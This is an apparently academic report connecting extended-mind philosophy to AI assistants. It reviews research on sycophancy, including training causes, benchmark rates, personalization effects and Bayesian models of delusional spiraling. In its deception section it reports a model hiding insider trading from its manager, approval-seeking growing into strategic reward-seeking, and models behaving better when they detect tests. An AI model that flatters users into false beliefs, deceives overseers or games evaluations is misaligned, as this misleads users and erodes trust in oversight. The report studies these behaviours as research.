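Most replies try to show that Otto can exercise an ability without paying attention to the notebook. Pritchard himself supplied a starting point. He could hardly require people to reflect on their eyesight, since a child learns about her surroundings by looking, without knowing why looking works. He suggested that even a new and unexamined device could be weakly integrated if the person would respond to any discrepancy between it and their other sources.

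Palermos develops this suggestion with two examples from the philosopher John Greco. In one, a brain lesion reliably causes its victim to believe that he has a brain lesion. In the other, a student picks the correct method for a mathematics problem on a whim. Both processes are reliable, but neither seems to give knowledge. The lesion produces a belief that makes no sense in light of anything else the victim thinks. The student has no habit of using the method, so she has had no chance to learn where it fails. Palermos concludes that a process becomes an ability when it interacts with the rest of a person's thinking in a way that lets the person notice when it goes wrong.

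People who have such an ability don't need positive reasons to trust it. According to Palermos, it is enough that the process is in fact reliable, that they want to believe what is true, and that they have no doubts about using it in the circumstances. The monitoring happens in the background and goes unnoticed until something clashes. In Greco's example, someone who seems to see a cat asleep on the couch simply believes it is there, but someone who half-glimpses a mouse running across the floor waits for a better look. Neither needs to know how eyesight works. Similarly, Otto would have noticed if his notebook had kept sending him to the wrong street. Because it hasn't, he can trust it without thinking about it, as Clark's endorsement condition also requires.

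Clark thinks even this demands too much, because Otto must be able to become aware that the notebook is unreliable in some circumstances. He proposes instead that the monitoring is unconscious. He relies on predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience that says the brain constantly predicts sensory input and uses its errors to make better predictions. On this theory, the brain also estimates how reliable each source is at the moment and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. In fog, for example, it relies less on vision, without the person having to decide to do so.

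He illustrates the idea with two new versions of the Temp case, in which the helper takes every Wednesday off. In the first, Temp notices that projects based on his temperature readings tend to fail on Wednesdays, so he stops trusting the thermometer on that day. Temp now meets Pritchard's weaker condition, but he does so by thinking about the thermometer.

In the second version, Temp2 never notices that the readings are bad on Wednesdays. She sees the word "Wednesday" on her computer screen in the morning, and over time her brain comes to associate it with bad readings. On Wednesdays she looks at the thermometer and ignores what it shows. If the helper began to take Tuesdays off instead, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark counts this as epistemic hygiene, meaning that it keeps unreliable information from becoming belief, even though Temp2 may never have thought about the thermometer. He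 argues that Otto's brain can assess how reliable the notebook is in the same way. The notebook then stays out of Otto's attention, as memory does, but the beliefs he gets from it still depend on an ability of his.

Naeem doubts that this is a new answer, because Clark's agent responds to evidence against her source much as Pritchard's does. A more serious objection concerns defeaters, which are reasons that remove the justification a belief would otherwise have. If Temp2 hears that the thermometer is broken, she has a defeater for her belief about the temperature. Naeem argues that mechanisms in her brain might become sensitive to the fault without enabling her, as a person, to use the thermometer responsibly.

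Record and Miller make a similar complaint in *Taking iPhone Seriously*. They imagine someone who gets the right answers to complex calculations without any awareness of how, and so can't explain or justify them. They think responsible people sometimes have to do more. A driver whose phone suggests a strange route may need to ask what is wrong with it, and a vague sense of unease isn't enough. This seems right when a lot depends on the answer or when other people are entitled to an explanation. It is less convincing for ordinary facts such as addresses, which most people remember without being able to say how.

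Clark allows that conscious checking has value, and he expects people to check most new tools at first and stop as the tools become familiar. Pritchard said that adding a new device "cries out for the agent to take a reflective stance" on its reliability. Clark disagrees because a well-designed device might need no trial period. He borrows Fred Adams's example of replacement lenses for cataracts, which patients can trust from the start. An AI assistant is harder to fit into either pattern. If a company changes the model without the user noticing, the user's early checks applied to a different system, and no second trial period follows.

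### Answers that let Otto check

The dilemma also assumes that checking a tool stops it from being part of the mind. Andrada, in *Epistemic complementarity*, rejects the idea that a tool must need as little care as memory does to be part of the mind. Evolution has tested human senses over a long time, and when they work well they are mostly reliable without effort. Tools have no such history. Andrada sides with theorists who put less weight on parity. If the parts of a system differ in what they do, they may also differ in how much care they need, so Otto could check his notebook and it could still be part of his mind.

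On this view, the right amount of checking depends on the user, the technology and the social practices around it. Andrada adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's idea that someone who buys a device from a recognised manufacturer is entitled to expect that the manufacturer followed the relevant standards. Good standards can therefore reduce the checking that users need to do. For an assistant, the amount needed would depend partly on the company that trained it.

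Ordinary memory gives this position some support. If Inga has only a hazy recollection of an address and looks it up to make sure, the recollection is still hers. Record and Miller observe that Clark could have said the same about Otto's notebook, on the principle that inner and outer resources deserve equal treatment. He instead treated Otto's suspicion as disqualifying the notebook in his reply to Sterelny. Andrada's position avoids this asymmetry, but it needs another way to separate parts of a mind from tools that a person merely uses well. The proposed test, degree of integration, gives no sharp boundary.

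Record and Miller want to drop the trust condition, and their main example is a driver who navigates by phone. They distinguish monitoring the phone, such as glancing at it to see that the screen is still on, from actively checking it, such as comparing its instructions with the street signs. A driver can monitor the phone and still trust it. They draw on a study of drivers by Barry Brown and Eric Laurier to argue that skilled drivers check a good deal, because maps can be out of date, instructions can come too late, and people enter the wrong destination. Drivers who trusted their devices completely have ended up on train tracks and in the sea.

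So the trust condition has the odd result that the phone can be part of the mind of a driver who follows it into the sea, but not of one who reads the signs. Record and Miller think the problem gets worse when we consider what is at stake. A doctor about to perform surgery needs more evidence that the procedure is safe than someone watching a medical drama. If high stakes call for checking, and checking stops a phone from being part of its owner's mind, the phone will move in and out of the mind as the risks change. They conclude that philosophers should reject the condition and re-evaluate the extended mind thesis. They consider replacing trust with a requirement that people take responsibility for the information they use, but regard this as a large departure from the original idea.

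Carter and Kallestrup (2018), in *Extended circularity*, also find the trust-and-glue conditions inadequate, but want to add to them. They discuss Keith Lehrer's case of TrueTemp, who does not know that he has a device in his head that regularly gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. They think the device meets all three of Clark's conditions, yet TrueTemp does not seem to know the temperature, plausibly because he has never acknowledged that the device is reliable.

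A reviewer for NDPR (2018), an outlet for reviews of philosophy books, describes an added condition: the person must endorse the resource's reliability, and must do so reliably and without circular reasoning. Otto cannot meet this condition, because using the notebook to show that the notebook is reliable would be circular, and his memory is too poor for him to judge how it has performed. The reviewer replies that most theories of knowledge have trouble with circularity, so the extended mind may be no worse off than its rivals. Most users of assistants are better placed than Otto, since their memories work and they have other sources to consult. They could meet the condition if whatever they compare the assistant with is a good guide to its reliability.

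### An assistant that never raises the alarm

Background monitoring works only if errors cause clashes, as Palermos assumes they do. Clashes often reveal a notebook's errors. But when a sycophantic assistant repeats a user's mistake, its answer fits what the user already believes, so nothing clashes. Palermos also cites psychological research suggesting that people start to reason analytically only when something feels hard to process, and a fluent reply that agrees with the user is unlikely to feel that way.

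Clark's example of conscious checking has the same weakness. He says that if a calculator showed a number far from his rough estimate, he might ask whether it was faulty or whether he had pressed the wrong key. If the calculator moved every result towards his estimate, he would have no reason to ask. The user of a sycophantic assistant is also in a worse position than Temp. Temp's helper keeps Temp's beliefs true by adjusting the room to fit the thermometer, whereas a sycophant in effect adjusts the thermometer to fit what Temp already thinks, which does nothing to make those beliefs true.

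This report's own calculation shows how far a monitor could go wrong. Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70 per cent of the time, while an honest source is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the user is right. The two agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) and when both are wrong (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), so they agree on 62 per cent of questions.

Now suppose that a sycophantic source agrees with the user 95 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is. It is right when it agrees with a correct user (0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665) or disagrees with a mistaken one (0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015). In total it is right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less than the user's own 70 per cent. Over 1,000 questions, the two sources compare as follows.

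| Out of 1,000 questions | Honest source | Sycophantic source |
|---|---|---|
| Source is right | 800 | 680 |
| Source agrees with the user | 620 | 950 |
| Source disagrees with the user | 380 | 50 |
| Source contradicts one of the user's 300 errors | 240 | 15 |
| Chance that the user is right when the source agrees | 90% | 70% |

A monitor that treats every disagreement as a sign of trouble would raise 380 alarms about the honest source and only 50 about the sycophant, so it would rate the worse source as much better. The honest source's disagreements are valuable because the user is wrong in 240 of those 380 cases. Its agreement is also valuable because it raises the chance that the user is right from 70 per cent to 90, whereas the sycophant's agreement leaves that chance at 70.

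Users are unlikely to monitor a source quite this crudely. A sensible user might allow for their own mistakes and reason that even a perfect source would agree with them only 70 per cent of the time, so agreement of 95 per cent is suspicious. But this requires users to know how often they are wrong, and it does not catch milder flattery. A source could be like the honest one except that it adopts the user's answer on a random fifth of the questions. It would agree with the user almost 70 per cent of the time, so the user would judge it nearly perfect, although it would be right only 78 per cent of the time. Formal models of users who update rationally, discussed later, treat such reasoning more fully.

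A defender of Clark could object that, in his theory, the brain learns from prediction errors and does not measure agreement. Temp2 must have had some evidence, apart from the thermometer, that the Wednesday readings were bad. This is a good reply wherever users find out that an answer was wrong, as Otto would on 51st Street. If they find out whether every answer was right, they will see that the honest source is right 80 per cent of the time and the sycophant 68 per cent. With 100 answers from each, that gap is about twice the standard error, so a user could begin to tell them apart. Otto's brain might even learn that the assistant does badly after he has stated an opinion, as Temp2's brain learned that the thermometer did badly on Wednesdays.

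However, people also ask assistants whether they were right in a quarrel or whether a business plan is sound, and the answer may come years later or not at all. Suppose a monitor scores each reply against the outcome when there is one, and otherwise against the user's own opinion. If outcomes settle a fraction *f* of the questions, the honest source scores 0.62 + 0.18*f* and the sycophant scores 0.95 − 0.27*f*. The honest source scores higher only when *f* is greater than about 0.73. The exact threshold depends on the numbers chosen and on giving both kinds of clash equal weight, but a monitor of this kind can need feedback on a large share of questions before it ranks the better source higher.

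The calculation undermines Palermos's further assumption that a process which has caused no trouble in the past will be reliable. It does not refute his definition of knowledge, because he restricts knowledge to reliable processes and so would not say that people learn things from a source that is right 68 per cent of the time. The difficulty remains for an assistant that is reliable overall but defers to its user on the few questions where the user holds a firm opinion. On those questions, the absence of any alarm gives the user no evidence that the answer is true, even when it is. If Otto already believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and the assistant agrees, but would also have agreed to 51st, any knowledge he has of the address does not come from the assistant.

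Carter and Kallestrup's condition fares better because it requires an endorsement that is itself reliable. A user does not meet this condition by trusting the assistant because it keeps confirming their opinions, or by asking it whether it is reliable. Asking is circular, and a sycophantic assistant would tend to give whichever answer the user seemed to hope for.

The proposals that allow active checking, from Andrada and from Record and Miller, hold up best, but a lot depends on which replies the user checks. Users naturally check the ones that surprise them. A user who looked into every disagreement would examine 140 of the honest source's 200 errors but only 35 of the sycophant's 320, because in the other 285 cases the sycophant has repeated the user's own mistake. The user would also have to check some answers that already seem right, using something that does not depend on the user's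 opinion. Drivers can rely on street signs because nobody moves them to match where a driver thinks the road goes. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" or repeating the same leading question does not provide an independent check.

Deliberately testing answers that feel right is very different from how people usually treat a clear memory. Under Clark's original conditions, the dilemma therefore still holds for a sycophantic assistant whenever the user's mistakes are slow to come to light. On Andrada's view, the assistant could be part of the user's mind even while the user tests it. But the user would then be treating part of their own mind much as a careful listener treats a speaker who likes to please, and theories of testimony offer more guidance on when to believe such a speaker.

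## Measurements of how assistants flatter, mislead and follow framing

The sycophantic source in the last section's calculation agreed with its user 95 per cent of the time. Tests of real assistants have found sycophancy rates from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, depending on the model, the kind of question and how the testers define sycophancy. How companies train their models partly explains these rates.

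### How training can reward agreement

Engineers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate good answers to instructions. In the next stage, preference training, raters compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices to score replies, then adjust the assistant to give high-scoring replies more often. If raters tend to choose replies that agree with the user, the reward model will give such replies high scores.

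In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also analyzed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias changes the assistant. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known kind of preference training. In their idealised version of this training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's score and β measures how hard the engineers push for high scores. Training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when the average of e^(β*r*) is higher for its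 replies that agree with a false belief than for its replies that correct it.

In a hypothetical example, a model endorses a false belief in 20 per cent of its replies, and raters choose an endorsement over a correction 60 per cent of the time. Under the usual statistical model of raters' choices, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5 to the power β, where β is the strength of the training. Endorsements rise to 27 per cent of replies when β is 1, and to about 65 per cent when β is 5. If raters had preferred corrections by the same margin, training with β at 5 would have cut endorsements to about 3 per cent. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model endorse a false belief much more often, but only if it sometimes endorsed the belief before training.

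Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreeing replies higher than correcting ones. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

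Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, and 88.7 per cent agreed that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that much of it appears earlier in training. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, using three benchmarks (standard sets of prompts with rules for scoring the replies). Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

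Human preference data also favour agreement less than is usually assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines three datasets of human choices between replies. In the dataset with the largest bias toward agreement, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent. In the dataset with the smallest bias, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

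These results are compatible with the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, because that mechanism amplifies a tendency the model must already have and works in either direction depending on the prompt. But the results are evidence against raters being the whole cause. It is unclear how far they apply to the big commercial assistants, because the companies don't release copies of their models from intermediate stages of training.

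Companies also train models on scores from other language models, which grade replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write such criteria for attractive-sounding values. Its criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on criteria for 20 values, and it agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite values. They had chosen those 20 values as likely to encourage sycophancy. Among values picked at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

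### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. One of the new training signals came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

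OpenAI's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

When users rate replies with a thumbs-up button, they are rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than independent rating does, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that shares it. They have not tested the conjecture, but the Meta study gives it some support. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts, agreeable replies to invalid moral claims won more often than they lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In another collection, which sampled raters across five countries to study differences in values, such replies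 lost slightly more often than they won. The two collections differ in many other ways, though.

### Flattery in personal advice

Many questions that people ask assistants have no agreed answer. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed a benchmark called ELEPHANT for such questions. They defined social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face" too much, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person tries to keep up in company.

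One study compared eight models' replies to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice with answers people had written. GPT-4o labelled each reply, and three human annotators checked a sample of its labels. On average, the models offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of replies, compared with 22 per cent for people. They used indirect language in 87 per cent, compared with 20, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90 per cent, compared with 60.

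Cheng and colleagues also used posts from a Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was in the wrong. When readers had blamed the person posting, the models still said that person was not in the wrong in 42 per cent of cases on average. In one case, the poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The group's later study, which compared 11 models with human advisers, is covered with the experiments on users.

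A newer version of ELEPHANT presents each quarrel from both sides. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going to a bar without making dinner, and in the other version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. If a model finds neither person at fault when each tells the story, its verdict depends on who is telling it. The benchmark uses quarrels in which readers had sided with the original poster, which makes it less likely that neither person was at fault.

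Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this version on four assistants. Researchers usually send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which is meant for software developers, whereas most people use the company's website. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 replies using both methods. The table gives the combined share of sycophantic results for validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing and clearing both sides.

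| Assistant | Through the API | Through the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four assistants were more sycophantic on the website, which suggests that most published tests understate the sycophancy the public encounters. DeepSeek was the exception. It cleared both sides of a quarrel in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the API but only 43.0 per cent on its website. Klem and Peters could not identify the cause. Websites add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and instructions to be warm may make assistants more sycophantic. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the table is better evidence about the gap between API and website than about any current assistant.

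The figures from records of real use are lower. In a 2026 study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent. The rate was 38 per cent in conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent in those about relationships. The Ye survey paper cites another Anthropic finding, that sycophancy occurred in 18 per cent of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9 per cent of the others.

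The 9 per cent figure and the rates in the table could both be right. Klem and Peters chose quarrels in which someone deserved criticism, while many real requests for guidance offer no opportunity for flattery. Anthropic was also judging its own product by its own definition. Its breakdown by subject may be more useful than its average, because people asking about a relationship usually give only their own side, which the assistant can't check against another source.

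### The same question in different words

The assistant imagined in Section 2 gives Otto the right address when he asks neutrally and the wrong one when he suggests it. *When Truth Is Overridden* measured this effect in seven open models of similar, fairly small size. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and added a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the stated opinion, since a weak model would sometimes have picked the same wrong option without it.

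The user's claimed expertise had little effect on how often the models agreed. Calling the user a beginner or an authority changed no model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4 percentage points. Grammatical person had a larger effect, with models agreeing 13.6 per cent more often on average with "I believe" than with "they believe".

The researchers also examined the internal activity of two of the models. A preference for the correct answer built up in the later layers when the user gave no opinion, but never became strong when the user gave a wrong one. Copying the internal activity from a run without the opinion into a run with it made the model agree with the user less. This supports the suggestion in section 2 that a model can have the correct answer available and still not give it.

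*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research showing that measured sycophancy changes substantially when a view is put as a question instead of an assertion. It also cites a test by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, across seven tasks, reversed 46 per cent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on relationship advice, cites evidence that models give way to feedback more readily in conversation than when asked to evaluate it.

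An assistant can give different answers to the same prompt. Klem and Peters sent each prompt to each website three times, in separate conversations. For about a quarter of the combinations of assistant, post and type of behaviour, the three replies did not all receive the same label. A single change of answer after rewording is therefore weak evidence that framing affects the assistant, and researchers need many matched pairs to distinguish framing effects from chance.

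### When giving way is reasonable

A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tests whether models treat it that way. The researchers asked two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet) questions that each model could answer correctly. They then added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied who made it.

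The models followed the user's unsupported claim more often than one from a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than either. They were also more influenced by a source described as having been right more often in the past. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. The small models in the earlier experiment were unaffected by claims of expertise. The newer ones do respond to signs of reliability, but the earlier experiment varied the user's credentials, while this one mostly varied outside sources.

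This makes sycophancy hard to remove on its own. In a further test, where half of the suggested answers were correct and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions more than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it also resisted suggestions from credible sources. Opus adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's 27 per cent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 per cent for Sonnet. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to accept good corrections. An assistant that never gave in to Otto would be no use to him if the museum moved, because it would reject his correction.

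### What the assistant knows about its user

Many assistants also keep notes on their users and adapt to them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how this affects the assistants' advice. They had 38 students at MIT and Penn State use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each.

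The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the poster. Each ended by asking whether the person had been wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it suggested no fault at all. Without any background, the rate of sycophantic replies ranged from 30 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini.

Adding a short profile of a student, based on the two weeks of conversation, raised the estimated rate of sycophancy by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversations raised it by 25 points, but the profile made no significant difference. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1, so memory does not inevitably lead to sycophancy. The exact sizes of these effects are less certain than their general direction, because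 there were only ten scenarios, all answered in 75 words or fewer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect in a larger test. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to elicit agreement with that user, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message written for them raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the effect depended on the match between the user and the message.

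Findings differ on whether a long conversation makes assistants more agreeable regardless of its content. Unrelated text made two of the models in the student experiment more agreeable, and in Zewe's article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that length may sometimes matter more than content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, found that a long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement.

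The Meta study also sorted its messages by how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent of messages from those who seemed very open to it. The users least likely to seek a second opinion may therefore get the most misplaced agreement.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant their explanations of politics. They asked two models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, with and without access to a student's conversations, and had the student rate how closely each version matched their own views. Access to the conversations improved the match only when the model could correctly infer the student's views, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A slanted explanation may contain no false statements,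 so a user could check all of it and still miss the arguments that the assistant left out.

### Disagreement about what counts

Ye and colleagues found that 94.3 per cent of their 106 experts considered sycophancy a significant problem. The experts disagreed more when asked to rate 24 kinds of behaviour from highly non-sycophantic (−3) to highly sycophantic (+3). Their average ratings were very reliable (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but individual experts' ratings agreed only weakly with each other (0.18).

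The experts agreed most about an assistant that abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They also recognised unwarranted praise, with an average rating of 1.74. They rated deference through tone or softened criticism close to neutral, although ELEPHANT counts softened criticism as sycophancy. Research has concentrated on the clearest cases. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 studied open agreement with a checkable error and only one studied implicit deference to the user's abilities or status.

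The choice of measure can reverse a model's ranking. SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's factual answers, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. Both results could be right, since a model might abandon a correct answer under pressure and still tell people plainly that they behaved badly.

A more serious complaint is that ELEPHANT penalises kindness. According to *FIGS* (2026), ELEPHANT's validation score flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply, and a reply can pass by being cold. The 76 per cent figure for emotional validation is therefore poor evidence that assistants mislead people. The results on how often assistants clear both sides of a quarrel are much better evidence, because an assistant can be considerate without changing its verdict depending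 on who tells the story.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more strictly, with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the assistant shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply a worse guide to what is true or well supported. This definition fits the concern about extended minds better than counting warm phrases does. The third condition is hard to apply to questions about spirituality or a failing marriage, where people disagree about what a well-supported answer would be.

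### Deception

One recent taxonomy, which Ye and colleagues cite, defines deception broadly and classes sycophancy as a type of it. Most researchers who measure sycophancy make no claim about motive, since they can't observe one. Studies of strategic deception use a stricter definition, which requires that the model mislead someone because the false belief would serve a goal. Typical signs are that the model has the correct information, gives it in other circumstances, and conceals it from the person whose mistake would serve that goal.

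In an early demonstration of AI deception in 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trader in a simulated company that was under pressure to make money. The model often traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. Experiments like this are strong evidence that a model can deceive strategically, but weak evidence about how often ordinary users encounter it, because the researchers built a situation with both a motive and an opportunity to deceive.

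There is also some evidence that flattery can lead to worse behaviour. Ye and colleagues cite Denison and others (2024), who found that models trained to seek approval in simple ways could go on to seek reward more strategically, and that standard safety training did not reliably prevent this.

The best available test suggests that everyday factual sycophancy in recent models isn't strategic. In the study of sycophancy as updating, the researchers told the four models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A model that could tell the user's claim was false but agreed only to please the user should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. The false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. The researchers checked that the models understood the instruction and could act on it. However, they had also told the models in both conditions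 that only correctness would count, which may have removed a reason to please anyone.

Which explanation is right affects how much weight a good test result deserves, though it may not matter to a user who ends up with a false belief. If a model detects signs of a test, it may behave better than it otherwise would, so its good results are weaker grounds for trusting it in ordinary use.

### From replies to beliefs

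Nearly all of these measurements score what the assistant writes. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed the existing methods and found none that explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, have since developed a measure based on people's ratings. The ratings separate into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, which people dislike to different degrees.

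A user can notice flattery without believing it. If an assistant tells each of two users that they were right in a quarrel, one may discount the verdict and the other may stop wondering whether to apologise, yet a benchmark gives both replies the same score. The trust-and-glue conditions depend on this difference because they concern what the user accepts without scrutiny. A low rate of sycophancy may still have a large effect on belief if the few sycophantic replies fall on the questions where the user relies on the assistant most.

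The MIT and Penn State experiment came closest to supplying the missing evidence. Students rated how closely political explanations matched their views, and about half the time they gave the same rating to an explanation that drew on their conversations and one that did not. Nobody asked them whether the explanations had changed those views. How far an agreeable reply should change a user's mind depends partly on what the user knows about the assistant, since someone who expects agreement can give it less weight.

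## Formal models of a rational user with an agreeable assistant

In formal models, even some users who reason perfectly become almost certain of something false after talking with an agreeable assistant. Researchers built these models to find out whether a user has to reason badly for an assistant to flatter them into a false belief.

### How a Bayesian revises a belief

A Bayesian holds each belief with some degree of confidence and revises it by a fixed rule. She estimates how probable the new evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false, then multiplies her odds by the ratio of the first probability to the second. Suppose she thinks a vaccine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, so her odds are 1 to 1. She then reads a report that had a 3 in 5 chance of appearing if the vaccine is safe and a 2 in 5 chance if it is dangerous. The ratio is 1.5, so her odds become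 1.5 to 1 and she is 60 per cent confident that the vaccine is safe. A second such report would raise her confidence to 69 per cent, while an equally strong report that the vaccine is dangerous would instead return it to 50 per cent.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* starts from the fact that, under this rule, a Bayesian's expectation of her later confidence equals her confidence now. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident, she should be more confident already. But her expectation depends on what she believes about where the evidence comes from. If those beliefs are wrong, the evidence can steadily move her confidence in one direction even though she applies the rule correctly.

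### A chatbot that agrees some of the time

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a model to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. In the model, a user and a chatbot discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is safe.

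The user starts each round by stating an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her confidence, so if she is 70 per cent sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot privately draws some relevant facts (two in the simulations) and makes a claim about one of them. The user then updates her belief.

The chatbot does not know the right answer either. In each round, it is sycophantic with probability π and impartial otherwise. When impartial, it picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully. When sycophantic, it gives whichever reply will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. It never tries to lead her to a particular conclusion, so a lasting false belief can come only from the repeated exchange.

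The user's update rule is:

new p(H) ∝ old p(H) × Σ p(facts | H) × p′(reply | facts)

Here H is one of the two answers, the sum covers every set of facts the chatbot might have drawn, and ∝ means that she rescales the results to add up to 1. p′ describes how she thinks the chatbot chooses its replies. Chandra and colleagues began with a naive user, who thinks the chatbot is always impartial, so each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, as the vaccine reports did.

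In the simulations, the vaccine is safe, each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing that way, and the user starts out undecided. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π between 0 and 1. They counted the users who at any point became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer, a level that takes 12 more replies for that answer than against it. Users hardly ever became this sure of it with an impartial chatbot. The rate was already significantly higher when a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and it reached half when all of them were. When all replies are sycophantic, they carry no information about the vaccine, and which answer the user becomes sure of depends on chance early in the conversation.

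Some of this harm comes from fabrication alone. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up random claims regardless of the user's opinion, and some of its users became sure of the falsehood too. But the sycophantic chatbot misled more users at every level of π above zero. Random claims tend to cancel out, whereas a sycophantic reply makes the user more likely to state the same opinion in the next round and receive more support for it.

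Based on the SycEval benchmark, π is estimated at roughly 50 to 70 per cent in leading models. Other measures of sycophancy give much lower rates, so the low values of π may better describe many ordinary conversations.

### True statements only

Chandra and colleagues simulated one possible remedy, a "factual" sycophant that cannot invent things but still chooses, from the facts it has drawn, the one that best supports the user's opinion. Fewer users ended up sure of the falsehood, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial level even when π was 0.1.

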